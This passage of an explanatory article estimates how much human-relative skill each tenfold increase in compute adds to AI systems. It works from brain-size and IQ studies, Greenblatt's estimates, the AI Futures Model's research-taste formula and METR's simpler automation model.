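| Siblings, brain scans | 0.18 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Pooled studies, lowest result | 0.10 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

For UK Biobank, even 7.0 SDs per OOM may be too low. Cox and colleagues corrected the correlation for age and sex, but the 9.5% spread includes the difference in average volume between men and women, which they cite as about 1.41 SDs. Removing that difference reduces the spread to roughly 7.8% within each sex and raises the rate to 8.5 SDs per OOM. Uncertainty about the spread therefore affects the rate about as much as the difference between a correlation of 0.24 and one of 0.30.

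### Whether larger brains cause higher intelligence

The calculation assumes that a larger brain makes a person more intelligent, but other factors could produce the correlation between brain size and intelligence. Greenblatt mentions ageing, which shrinks the brain and impairs thinking in other ways, and harmful mutations, which could do the same. Pietschnig and colleagues found the correlation across age groups, so ageing can't explain all of it. Family wealth might also contribute, by giving children better nutrition and schooling.

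Comparing siblings removes most differences between families. Early sibling studies had fewer than 100 participants and didn't find that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used much larger samples and, after correcting for measurement error, found a correlation within families of 0.18 for brain volume in 1,022 people and 0.19 for head circumference in 2,698. Using 0.18 in the formula assumes that siblings differ in brain volume and IQ by about the same fraction of the population's spread.

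Siblings can still differ in their mutations and illnesses, so researchers also use genetic data. Lee and Morris (2025) explain that if brain size affects intelligence, genetic variants that enlarge the brain should also raise IQ, but variants that raise IQ needn't enlarge the brain, because they can act in other ways. In the results they review, all 24 of the variants most clearly linked to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction, but only 62% of the 243 variants most clearly linked to IQ affected volume in the same direction. Lee and Morris conclude that the link is probably causal, but they note that the pattern weakens in larger studies. They suspect that volume is a proxy for the true cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain critical regions.

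Mendelian randomisation, which treats the random inheritance of genetic variants as a natural experiment, can estimate how much brain size affects intelligence. Korologou-Linden, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology*, found that one extra SD of intracranial volume raises cognitive ability by 0.22 SDs (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.33). They also found the reverse effect, with one extra SD of cognitive ability adding 0.40 SDs of volume in childhood. But some of the variants they used for ability explained more of the variation in volume than in ability, and the reverse effect weakened when they removed those variants. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* found that infant head size affects intelligence but found no such effect for birth weight or length, which suggests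 that the effect comes from the brain rather than from growth in general.

The difference between men and women is harder to reconcile with the calculation. *Comparative neuroimaging of sex differences in human and mouse brain anatomy* found that, among healthy young adults, men's brains were 13.5% larger on average than women's. With a correlation of 0.276 and a gap of 1.41 SDs, the formula predicts an average difference of nearly 6 IQ points, but studies find little or none. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* attributes this to differences in structure and connections that compensate for size. Average volume can therefore differ by one SD or more with no difference in average intelligence, at least when other features of the brain also differ.

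### Why similar brains differ so much in ability

These studies found a much stronger correlation than we would expect from machine learning. At Greenblatt's overall rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM, a brain 12% larger, or 0.049 OOMs, would add 0.06 SDs of IQ, less than one point. The correlations of 0.18 to 0.30 are three to five times as large.

*Scaling laws vs individual differences*, a blog post, describes a broader version of this puzzle. As developers enlarge a model, its loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls slowly. Suppose each doubling in size lowers the loss by 5%. A brain three SDs above average in volume is about twice as large as one three SDs below, so the two people's losses should differ by about 5%. Yet people differ enormously in what they achieve. The post points out that people with very high IQs make most intellectual advances, while people with very low IQs struggle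 with simple intellectual tasks.

The post considers four explanations, and they have different implications for the return to compute:

- Small differences in loss may separate people who can solve many more problems from people who can't. A model near the human level would then gain a lot of skill from a small reduction in loss, so the rate in SDs per OOM could be high.
- Human differences may be small but look large to us. Intelligence tests leave out the many tasks that everyone can do and those that nobody can. If one SD is a small step on a wider scale, an OOM could again add many of them.
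- People may differ mainly in how many harmful mutations they carry. These might add noise to the brain's signals, which would hurt reasoning over many steps more than recognising objects. It would also explain why people with higher IQs react faster, since a noisy brain needs longer to be sure of what it sees. In that case, most human variation says little about scale.
- Some brains may have a better design, so that they learn more with the same number of neurons. The post doubts this because large design differences should show up in scans and wouldn't produce a smooth normal distribution.

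The post favours a combination of the first and third explanations, with a small contribution from the second. One commenter suggested that people differ in settings comparable to a model's learning rate, such as how strongly the timing of signals changes a synapse. The post's author agreed that this was more plausible than differences in overall design, since such settings can vary continuously. The commenter also argued that motivation matters, because a child who enjoys mathematics practises it far more. The author largely disagreed, because people also differ in a general ability that doesn't depend on their interests.

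The puzzle concerns all differences in ability, whereas Greenblatt's calculation uses only the part related to brain volume. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation in IQ, and a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6%. Mutations or learning settings could explain most of the rest without changing the calculation. But if mutations also make brains smaller, they inflate the correlation, and comparing siblings doesn't fully remove that effect because siblings inherit different mutations.

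### Extending the trend to a brain ten times as large

Human brain volumes mostly lie within a factor of two of one another, so an estimate for a factor of ten goes far beyond the data and depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Greenblatt assumes that each SD multiplies volume by 1.12. If each SD instead adds 12% of the average volume, a brain ten times the average size is 75 SDs above average, and the rate is 22 SDs per OOM instead of 6. Studies of people can hardly distinguish the two assumptions, which imply brains that are 25% and 24% larger than average at two SDs above it. Greenblatt's assumption fits how AI systems improve with compute, but choosing it for that reason means taking the curve's shape from machine learning and only its slope from the brain data. Returns could also diminish at sizes that no human brain has reached.

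Even if differences in brain size cause differences in intelligence among people, that might not show what enlarging a single brain would do. If Lee and Morris are right that volume is a proxy for the number of neurons in critical regions, a larger brain would be more intelligent only if it had more of those neurons. The calculation would then have to use how much that number varies among people and how strongly it correlates with IQ, and either could differ from the figure for volume.

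Comparisons between species cover a much wider range of brain sizes, but volume is a poor guide to intelligence across species. Elephants and whales have larger brains than humans but are not more intelligent. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* attributes this to the greater density of neurons in primate brains. According to the post, intelligence rises only slowly with brain size among species with similar neuron density, though one commenter disputed that the evidence shows this.

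## How forecasters extend the figure past the best human

The forecasts that depend on this rate begin roughly where the human data end. Greenblatt considers the year after AI systems completely take over AI research, which he defines as the point when a company could remove all but five or ten of its researchers and lose less than 5% of its progress. He guesses that the AI systems would improve software enough in that year to add six OOMs of effective compute. He expects them to start out about as good as the best human researchers, so nearly all of the gain in skill would be above the human range.

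### Copies, speed and skill

In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt estimates that with each OOM, a company gets 3 times as many copies, and each copy runs 1.25 times as fast and is more skilled. He expresses the gain in skill either as a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals or as 1.2 SDs.

A 20-fold improvement in rank takes a system from the 1000th-best software engineer to the 50th-best. Ranks stop at first place, so one forecaster extends the scale by imagining more Earths. A system that improves another tenfold after reaching first place is as good as the best person from ten Earths.

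Copies and speed together multiply work by 3.75 per OOM, before any gain in skill. Greenblatt calls this split speculation about what is possible, and it may not be the best use of the gain. He includes copies partly because some work divides well among many weaker workers. Also, a company that wants several generations of models within a year has to keep training runs short, which favours smaller and faster models.

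The 1.2 figure is for better algorithms, so it takes into account improvements that only cut costs or only raise speed. If researchers put all their effort into skill and gave up those other gains, Greenblatt would expect perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 SDs per OOM, only slightly more. For ten times the hardware rather than better algorithms, he expects a smaller penalty for concentrating on one kind of gain.

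The figure is also for the period after AI systems have automated AI research, which mostly raises it. Greenblatt thinks the return is probably substantially lower at the current level of capability, though he hasn't studied the question much. He is sympathetic to a lower figure even for the later period, especially if no new paradigm arrives. He also mostly ignores methods that raise skill but need far more inference compute.

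The language models he examined gave about 1 SD per OOM. His estimate is higher, at 1.2, because he also considers brain size and expects AI systems to move closer to the brain's rate once they are well beyond human ability. Measuring a rate of 0.8 or 1.2 on today's models therefore wouldn't settle whether his estimate is right.

### The rank model and the SD model

Let q be the share of a profession that is still better than the system, and let x be the number of OOMs gained. The two models are

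rank model: q(x) = q(0) · 20^(−x)

SD model: q(x) = 1 − Φ(z + 1.2x)

Here z is the system's starting point in SDs above the median, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. Far above the median, 1 − Φ(z) is close to e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)), so in the SD model the logarithm of q falls roughly with the square of the distance from the median, and each further OOM divides the number of people ahead by a larger factor. In the rank model, the logarithm of q falls in a straight line because each OOM divides the number of people ahead by 20.

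The table shows how much skill one OOM of compute adds from different starting points. The middle column converts a gain of 1.2 SDs into ranks, and the last column converts a 20-fold gain in rank into SDs.

| Starting point, SDs above the median | SD model: people ahead shrink by a factor of | Rank model: SDs gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 11 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 33 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.82 |
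| 4 | 320 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.55 |

The models predict the same progress for a system that starts about 1.5 SDs above the median, at the 94th percentile. The rank model predicts faster progress below that point, and the SD model predicts faster progress above it. Greenblatt claims a constant gain in rank only for systems in the top quarter of a profession, so his claim doesn't cover the first row.

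He prefers the SD model overall but thinks the rank model may be better near the level of the top humans. Historically, AI systems took longer to cross that part of the range than the SD model predicts. If he is right, the rate just below the best human is less than 1.2 SDs per OOM. Under the rank model, a system that starts 3 SDs above the median gains 0.82 SDs from an OOM, and one that starts 4 SDs above gains 0.66.

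Greenblatt thinks the rank model predicts that skill will grow too slowly beyond the best human, and he uses Go to argue this. He considers the best Go program that current methods could train with 10^25 operations. He estimates that this program would be around 3 to 8 orders of magnitude of effective compute past the point where programs began to beat the best human, and he believes it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

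The rank model needs 6.9 OOMs to get that far, because 20^6.9 is about a billion. The SD model needs only 2.7. With a million Go players per Earth, the best player on one Earth is 4.75 SDs above the median and the best from a billion Earths is 7.9 SDs above it, a gap of about 3.2 SDs. The SD model therefore reaches the level he expects even at the bottom of his range of 3 to 8 OOMs, while the rank model reaches it only near the top. This tests the models only against his intuition, because the match he imagines can't be held.

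Greenblatt thinks human variation probably ends somewhere around 7 to 9 SDs above the median, if only because of physical limits on the brain. Past that point, no number of imaginary Earths would contain a person as good as the system, so he suggests treating SDs in the model as a measure of whatever underlying factor makes people differ. He assumes this factor is normally distributed among people and that more compute can push it beyond any level a person could reach.

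### Six orders of magnitude

Greenblatt's main example starts at full automation of AI research and adds six orders of magnitude. The number of copies grows by a factor of 3^6, or about 730, and their speed by a factor of 1.25^6, or 3.8. He rounds these to 1,000 and 4.

| | At full automation | Six OOMs later |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running in parallel | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
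| Equivalent number of human workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Skill in AI research | 10th-best person | about 6.7 SDs above the best person |
| Skill in similar fields | 100th-best person | about 6.2 SDs above the best person |

Greenblatt gets the starting speed of 50 by multiplying several guesses. A system that never rests gets 3 times as much done as a person working a normal week. He multiplies this by 5 for faster thinking, by 2 for better coordination and by 2 for handing easier parts to cheaper, faster models. The result is 60, which he rounds down to 50 in case he has overestimated.

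For skill, six OOMs at 1.2 SDs each add 7.2 SDs. In a field of two million people, the 10th-best person is about half an SD below the best, and the 100th-best is one SD below. Subtracting those distances from 7.2 gives the figures in the table, which Greenblatt rounds to about 6 SDs above the best human. Since the best person in such a field is about 5 SDs above the median, the system ends up about 11 SDs above the median. Greenblatt suggests picturing the improvement from the median professional to the best in the field, repeated starting from the best, plus one more SD.

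The rank model gives a much smaller result from the same six OOMs. In this model, each OOM of compute improves rank 20-fold, so six improve it 64 million-fold, or nearly 8 OOMs of rank. A system that starts as the 10th-best AI researcher would end up as good as the best person from about 6 million Earths, who would be 2.5 SDs above the best person on our Earth. This works out to 0.5 SDs per OOM of compute instead of 1.2. The choice between these two ways of extending the curve therefore matters more than most disagreements about how to measure the rate within the human range.

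Greenblatt's remarks suggest using the rank model up to the best human and the SD model afterwards. This hardly changes his answer, because the systems start so close to the top that the slower rank model covers only a short stretch. Going from 10th place to first takes 0.8 OOMs by rank. The other 5.2 OOMs add 6.3 SDs, compared with 6.7 when the SD model covers the whole distance.

Greenblatt also reaches a similar total by counting years. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, six OOMs is around five years of progress at the current rate. Suppose AI systems took two such years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to the level of its best few researchers. If the median employee is 1.5 SDs above the median of the whole field and the best few are 4.5 SDs above it, the systems gained 3 SDs in two years. At that pace, five more years would add 7.5 SDs.

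The two years are a supposition, so the closeness of 7.5 to 7.2 isn't evidence for either figure. The method also requires a correction if AI has already sped up research. In another of his examples, systems cross the same 3 SDs during 2027 while progress runs at three times its earlier rate. The crossing then counts as three years of ordinary progress, so five years of it add only 5 SDs. The method has the advantage of needing no estimate of compute, but nobody can apply it properly until AI systems have made the crossing.

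### What a standard deviation is worth

A system 6 SDs above the best human may not produce much more than that person. Greenblatt expects steeply diminishing returns in some fields. He suggests judging a field by how much more its very best people achieve than those about 2 SDs above its average. In AI research, the best scientists at a company seem to use computing power much better than the median scientist, so he sees no sign that returns diminish within the human range. But 6 SDs beyond the best is farther than the distance from the median to the best, and returns could collapse soon after the top of the human range even if they show no decline within it.

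The most explicit attempt to put a number on an SD is the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The AI Futures Project, which had published the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027* that April, built the model to forecast when AI systems will automate AI research and how quickly they will improve afterwards. In the model's first stage, AI systems learn to do all of a company's coding. Their research taste then rises to the level of the company's best researcher, and after that they keep improving themselves.

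Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In the model, it determines how much value a researcher gets from each experiment. The model assumes that taste is lognormally distributed, meaning that each SD multiplies it by the same factor. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. For someone s SDs above the median,

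taste = 3.7^(s / 3.1)

One SD therefore multiplies taste by 1.53. AI systems follow the same formula, and their s rises by a fixed number of SDs for each tenfold increase in effective compute. This is the SD model with a level of taste assigned to each value of s.

Six OOMs multiply taste by 21 at 1.2 SDs per OOM, and by about 25,000 at 4 SDs per OOM. The published rates differ by a factor of a few in SDs, but because output grows exponentially with SDs, the resulting values of each experiment differ by a factor of about a thousand.

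Greenblatt measures SDs across a profession of two million people, while the AI Futures Project measures them among the researchers at a single company. But in his example of the years, Greenblatt puts the gap between a company's median employee and its best few at 3 SDs of the wider field, almost the same as the 3.1 in the AI Futures Project's model. If his guess is about right, the two kinds of SD are close enough to compare.

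The model's milestones are also defined in SDs. In the model, a system qualifies as a superintelligent AI researcher when its lead over the company's best researcher is twice that person's lead over the median. The best researcher is 3.1 SDs above the median, so this milestone is at 9.3 SDs. Getting there from the best human's level takes 5.2 OOMs at Greenblatt's rate, and 1.6 OOMs at 4 SDs per OOM. For superintelligence in general, the developers compare systems with professionals in many jobs. They define the median professional as the person who would be at the median if everyone who takes the SAT had trained for that job, so that the bar doesn't depend on how large or selective each profession is.

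### Taste against harder ideas

Taste matters so much in the model because it can feed on itself. Better taste produces better software, and better software raises effective compute, which improves taste again. Working against this, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The model writes S for the efficiency of the software and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find:

growth of S per unit of time = S^(1−β) × research effort

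Research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which the company completes experiments. If effort stays constant, the growth rate of S falls with each doubling of S. If β is 0.315, which appears to be the value in the model's median case, effort has to rise by 24% per doubling to keep the growth rate constant.

Whether taste alone can supply that extra effort depends on the number of SDs per OOM, here called k. One SD is log2(3.7) / 3.1 = 0.61 doublings of taste, and one OOM is 3.32 doublings of effective compute. Dividing gives m, the number of doublings of taste for each doubling of effective compute:

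m = 0.61 · k / 3.32 ≈ 0.18 · k

With hardware and coding held constant, taste grows as S^m, so the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β). If m is greater than β, improving taste is enough to accelerate progress, a case the developers call a taste-only singularity. If m is smaller than β, progress slows unless something else contributes.

Under the same equations, taste doubles when S grows by a factor of 2^(1/m), and over that stretch the percentage growth rate of S changes by a factor of 2^((m−β)/m), so each doubling takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last. In AI Futures Project's median case, this multiplier is 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or 1.2, which means each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. If 0.315 is read as β and 0.248 as m, the slope is about 1.35 SDs per OOM, close to Greenblatt's estimate.

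The table applies the formula to other slopes, with β fixed at 0.315.

| SDs per OOM | Doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute | Length of each taste doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.18 | 1.65 |
| 1.2 | 0.22 | 1.35 |
| 1.35 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| 1.7 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 4.0 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Better taste alone keeps software growing at a constant rate if it improves by about 1.7 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt's overall figure is below this threshold, and his estimates from Go and brain size are above it. Over six OOMs, ideas become so much harder to find that research effort must rise 78-fold to maintain the growth rate. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, taste provides a 21-fold rise, so software ends up growing at about a quarter of its initial rate. At 4 SDs per OOM, it would end up growing over 300 times as fast as at the start, if nothing else limited it.

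These figures leave out most of the rest of the model. Companies also keep buying hardware, which raises effective compute even when taste can't sustain the growth alone. Automated coding also helps, but its effect fades because experiments need computing power, which extra programmers can't supply. The developers' 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is very wide, from 2 times to 201 times. The model also includes an upper limit on intelligence, which slows progress somewhat.

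To show their uncertainty, the developers run the model many times with different parameters. In 38% of the runs, improvements in taste alone make successive doublings faster. All the parameters vary between runs, so 38% isn't the developers' probability that the slope exceeds 1.7. In 17% of the runs, doublings speed up at least as much as in the median case of the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, in which each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With β at 0.315, matching that speedup would require a slope of about 3.5 SDs per OOM.

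Runs of the model can reach superintelligence without a taste-only singularity, and many do so quickly. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, the median run gets there about five years after coding is automated. Lifland expects it to take about two years, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production.

### Where the model's slope comes from

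The *AI 2027* model assumed faster progress after automation than the new model does. AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference to the rate at which taste improves, since the new model keeps the old estimate of how far top researchers exceed the median and uses a fairly aggressive estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find. The developers set that rate in the new model from how quickly AI systems have moved through the human range on various metrics.

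That is the same kind of evidence as the records of board games, examinations and contests, so agreement with Greenblatt's figure adds less support than an independent measurement would. None of those tests measures research taste, so the slope applies to it only if AI systems improve at choosing experiments about as fast, in standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute, as they improved at the tasks with human data.

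A direct measurement would require many researchers and several generations of models to choose among the same possible experiments, and someone to run those experiments to find out which choices were good. In a comment on a forum copy of the model's announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that this kind of measurement is now possible and that someone needs to do it. Another commenter thinks several studies of research ideas from language models already come close, and interprets them as showing that models from about a year earlier had roughly the taste of a doctoral student at a top university, if not better, at least in machine learning.

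The group revised its forecasts in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thinks automated coding requires, from three years to one. The reasons he lists all concern coding, and he doesn't list a change in how fast taste improves.

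### Whether 9 SDs means fifty times better ideas

The formula for taste is based on differences among people, but the model applies it far beyond the human range. Kwa objects that he has no idea whether someone 9 SDs above the median could find research ideas 50 times better than the median researcher's. He gets 50 from 3.7^(9/3), rounding 3.1 to 3. The model places a superintelligent AI researcher at almost exactly this level, so his objection applies to the forecast's main result.

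One of the developers replied that the model includes limits on taste, so taste grows more slowly than the exponential formula alone would give, and the exponential is a good approximation only around the human range. For that range, the developers had surveyed 12 people. They used the answers to compare the rise in taste per SD between the 90th percentile and the top researchers with the rise per SD between the median and the top. If every SD multiplies taste by the same factor, the ratio is 1. The median answer gave a ratio of 1.01 assuming a population of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 assuming 100.

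The developer advised taking this with "a huge grain of salt". Twelve people's impressions are weak evidence, and their answers concern differences among human researchers. The answers support a constant factor per SD up to about 3 SDs above the median, but the objection concerned values about 9 SDs above it. The limits on taste address part of that objection by ruling out the most extreme values, but the developers have to guess where the limits lie because no human researcher comes close enough to reveal them.

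Kwa also questions how the model combines researchers. It replaces human researchers with AI wherever AI has better taste, then averages the taste of everyone who remains. A few outstanding researchers probably contribute more than an average reflects, because they set the direction for everyone else. The developers agreed that another method might be better and said they had run out of time to change it.

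Another commenter questioned whether taste is a general ability. On this view, taste is a collection of rules of thumb that researchers learn from experiments, and it loses value as the field moves on to problems where the old rules no longer hold. AI systems could learn many of the existing rules quickly from textbooks and interviews, but they would need new experiments to keep their taste current. How fast they improved after that would depend heavily on how many experiments a company can run and how much its systems learn from each one. A fixed number of SDs per OOM doesn't separate those factors from compute.

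### METR's model without research taste

Kwa's alternative model, presented in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), leaves out taste and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He also objects to how strongly the AI Futures Model depends on time horizons. One of its parameters, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier or harder, can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

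Instead of measuring how skilled a system is, Kwa's model tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Human researchers, L in number, move to the tasks that remain. With computing power C, software efficiency S improves at the rate

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and to compute. If AI does 99% of the tasks, people can put 100 times as much labour into each remaining one. The share f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, so it approaches 100% but never reaches it.

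The steepness of that curve replaces SDs per OOM. Kwa assumes that raising f from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. On the same curve, going from 50% to 99% takes 3.0 to 8.4 OOMs. The steepness measures how quickly AI takes over the work that people do now, but a system that does a task brilliantly counts the same as one that does it adequately.

In the median simulation, AI does more than 99% of AI research by 2032. Most simulations also produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, even though AI always needs some human help and never has better taste than a person. Kwa takes this as evidence that very powerful AI could arrive in the 2030s even if the returns to superhuman skill are poor. He spent about 15 hours on the model, and its parameters are mostly educated guesses. He also doubts that anyone can test it on past data, because AI automated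 very little research before 2025.

METR's model can't replace the SD model for the period after AI systems match the best researchers. Kwa uses it to forecast when they will do so, and he acknowledges that progress afterwards could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient. But his model includes β, which has the same role as in the AI Futures Model, and he puts it anywhere from 0.3 to 1. With the AI Futures formula for taste, taste alone would make progress accelerate above 1.6 SDs per OOM if β is 0.3, and above 5.5 if β is 1.
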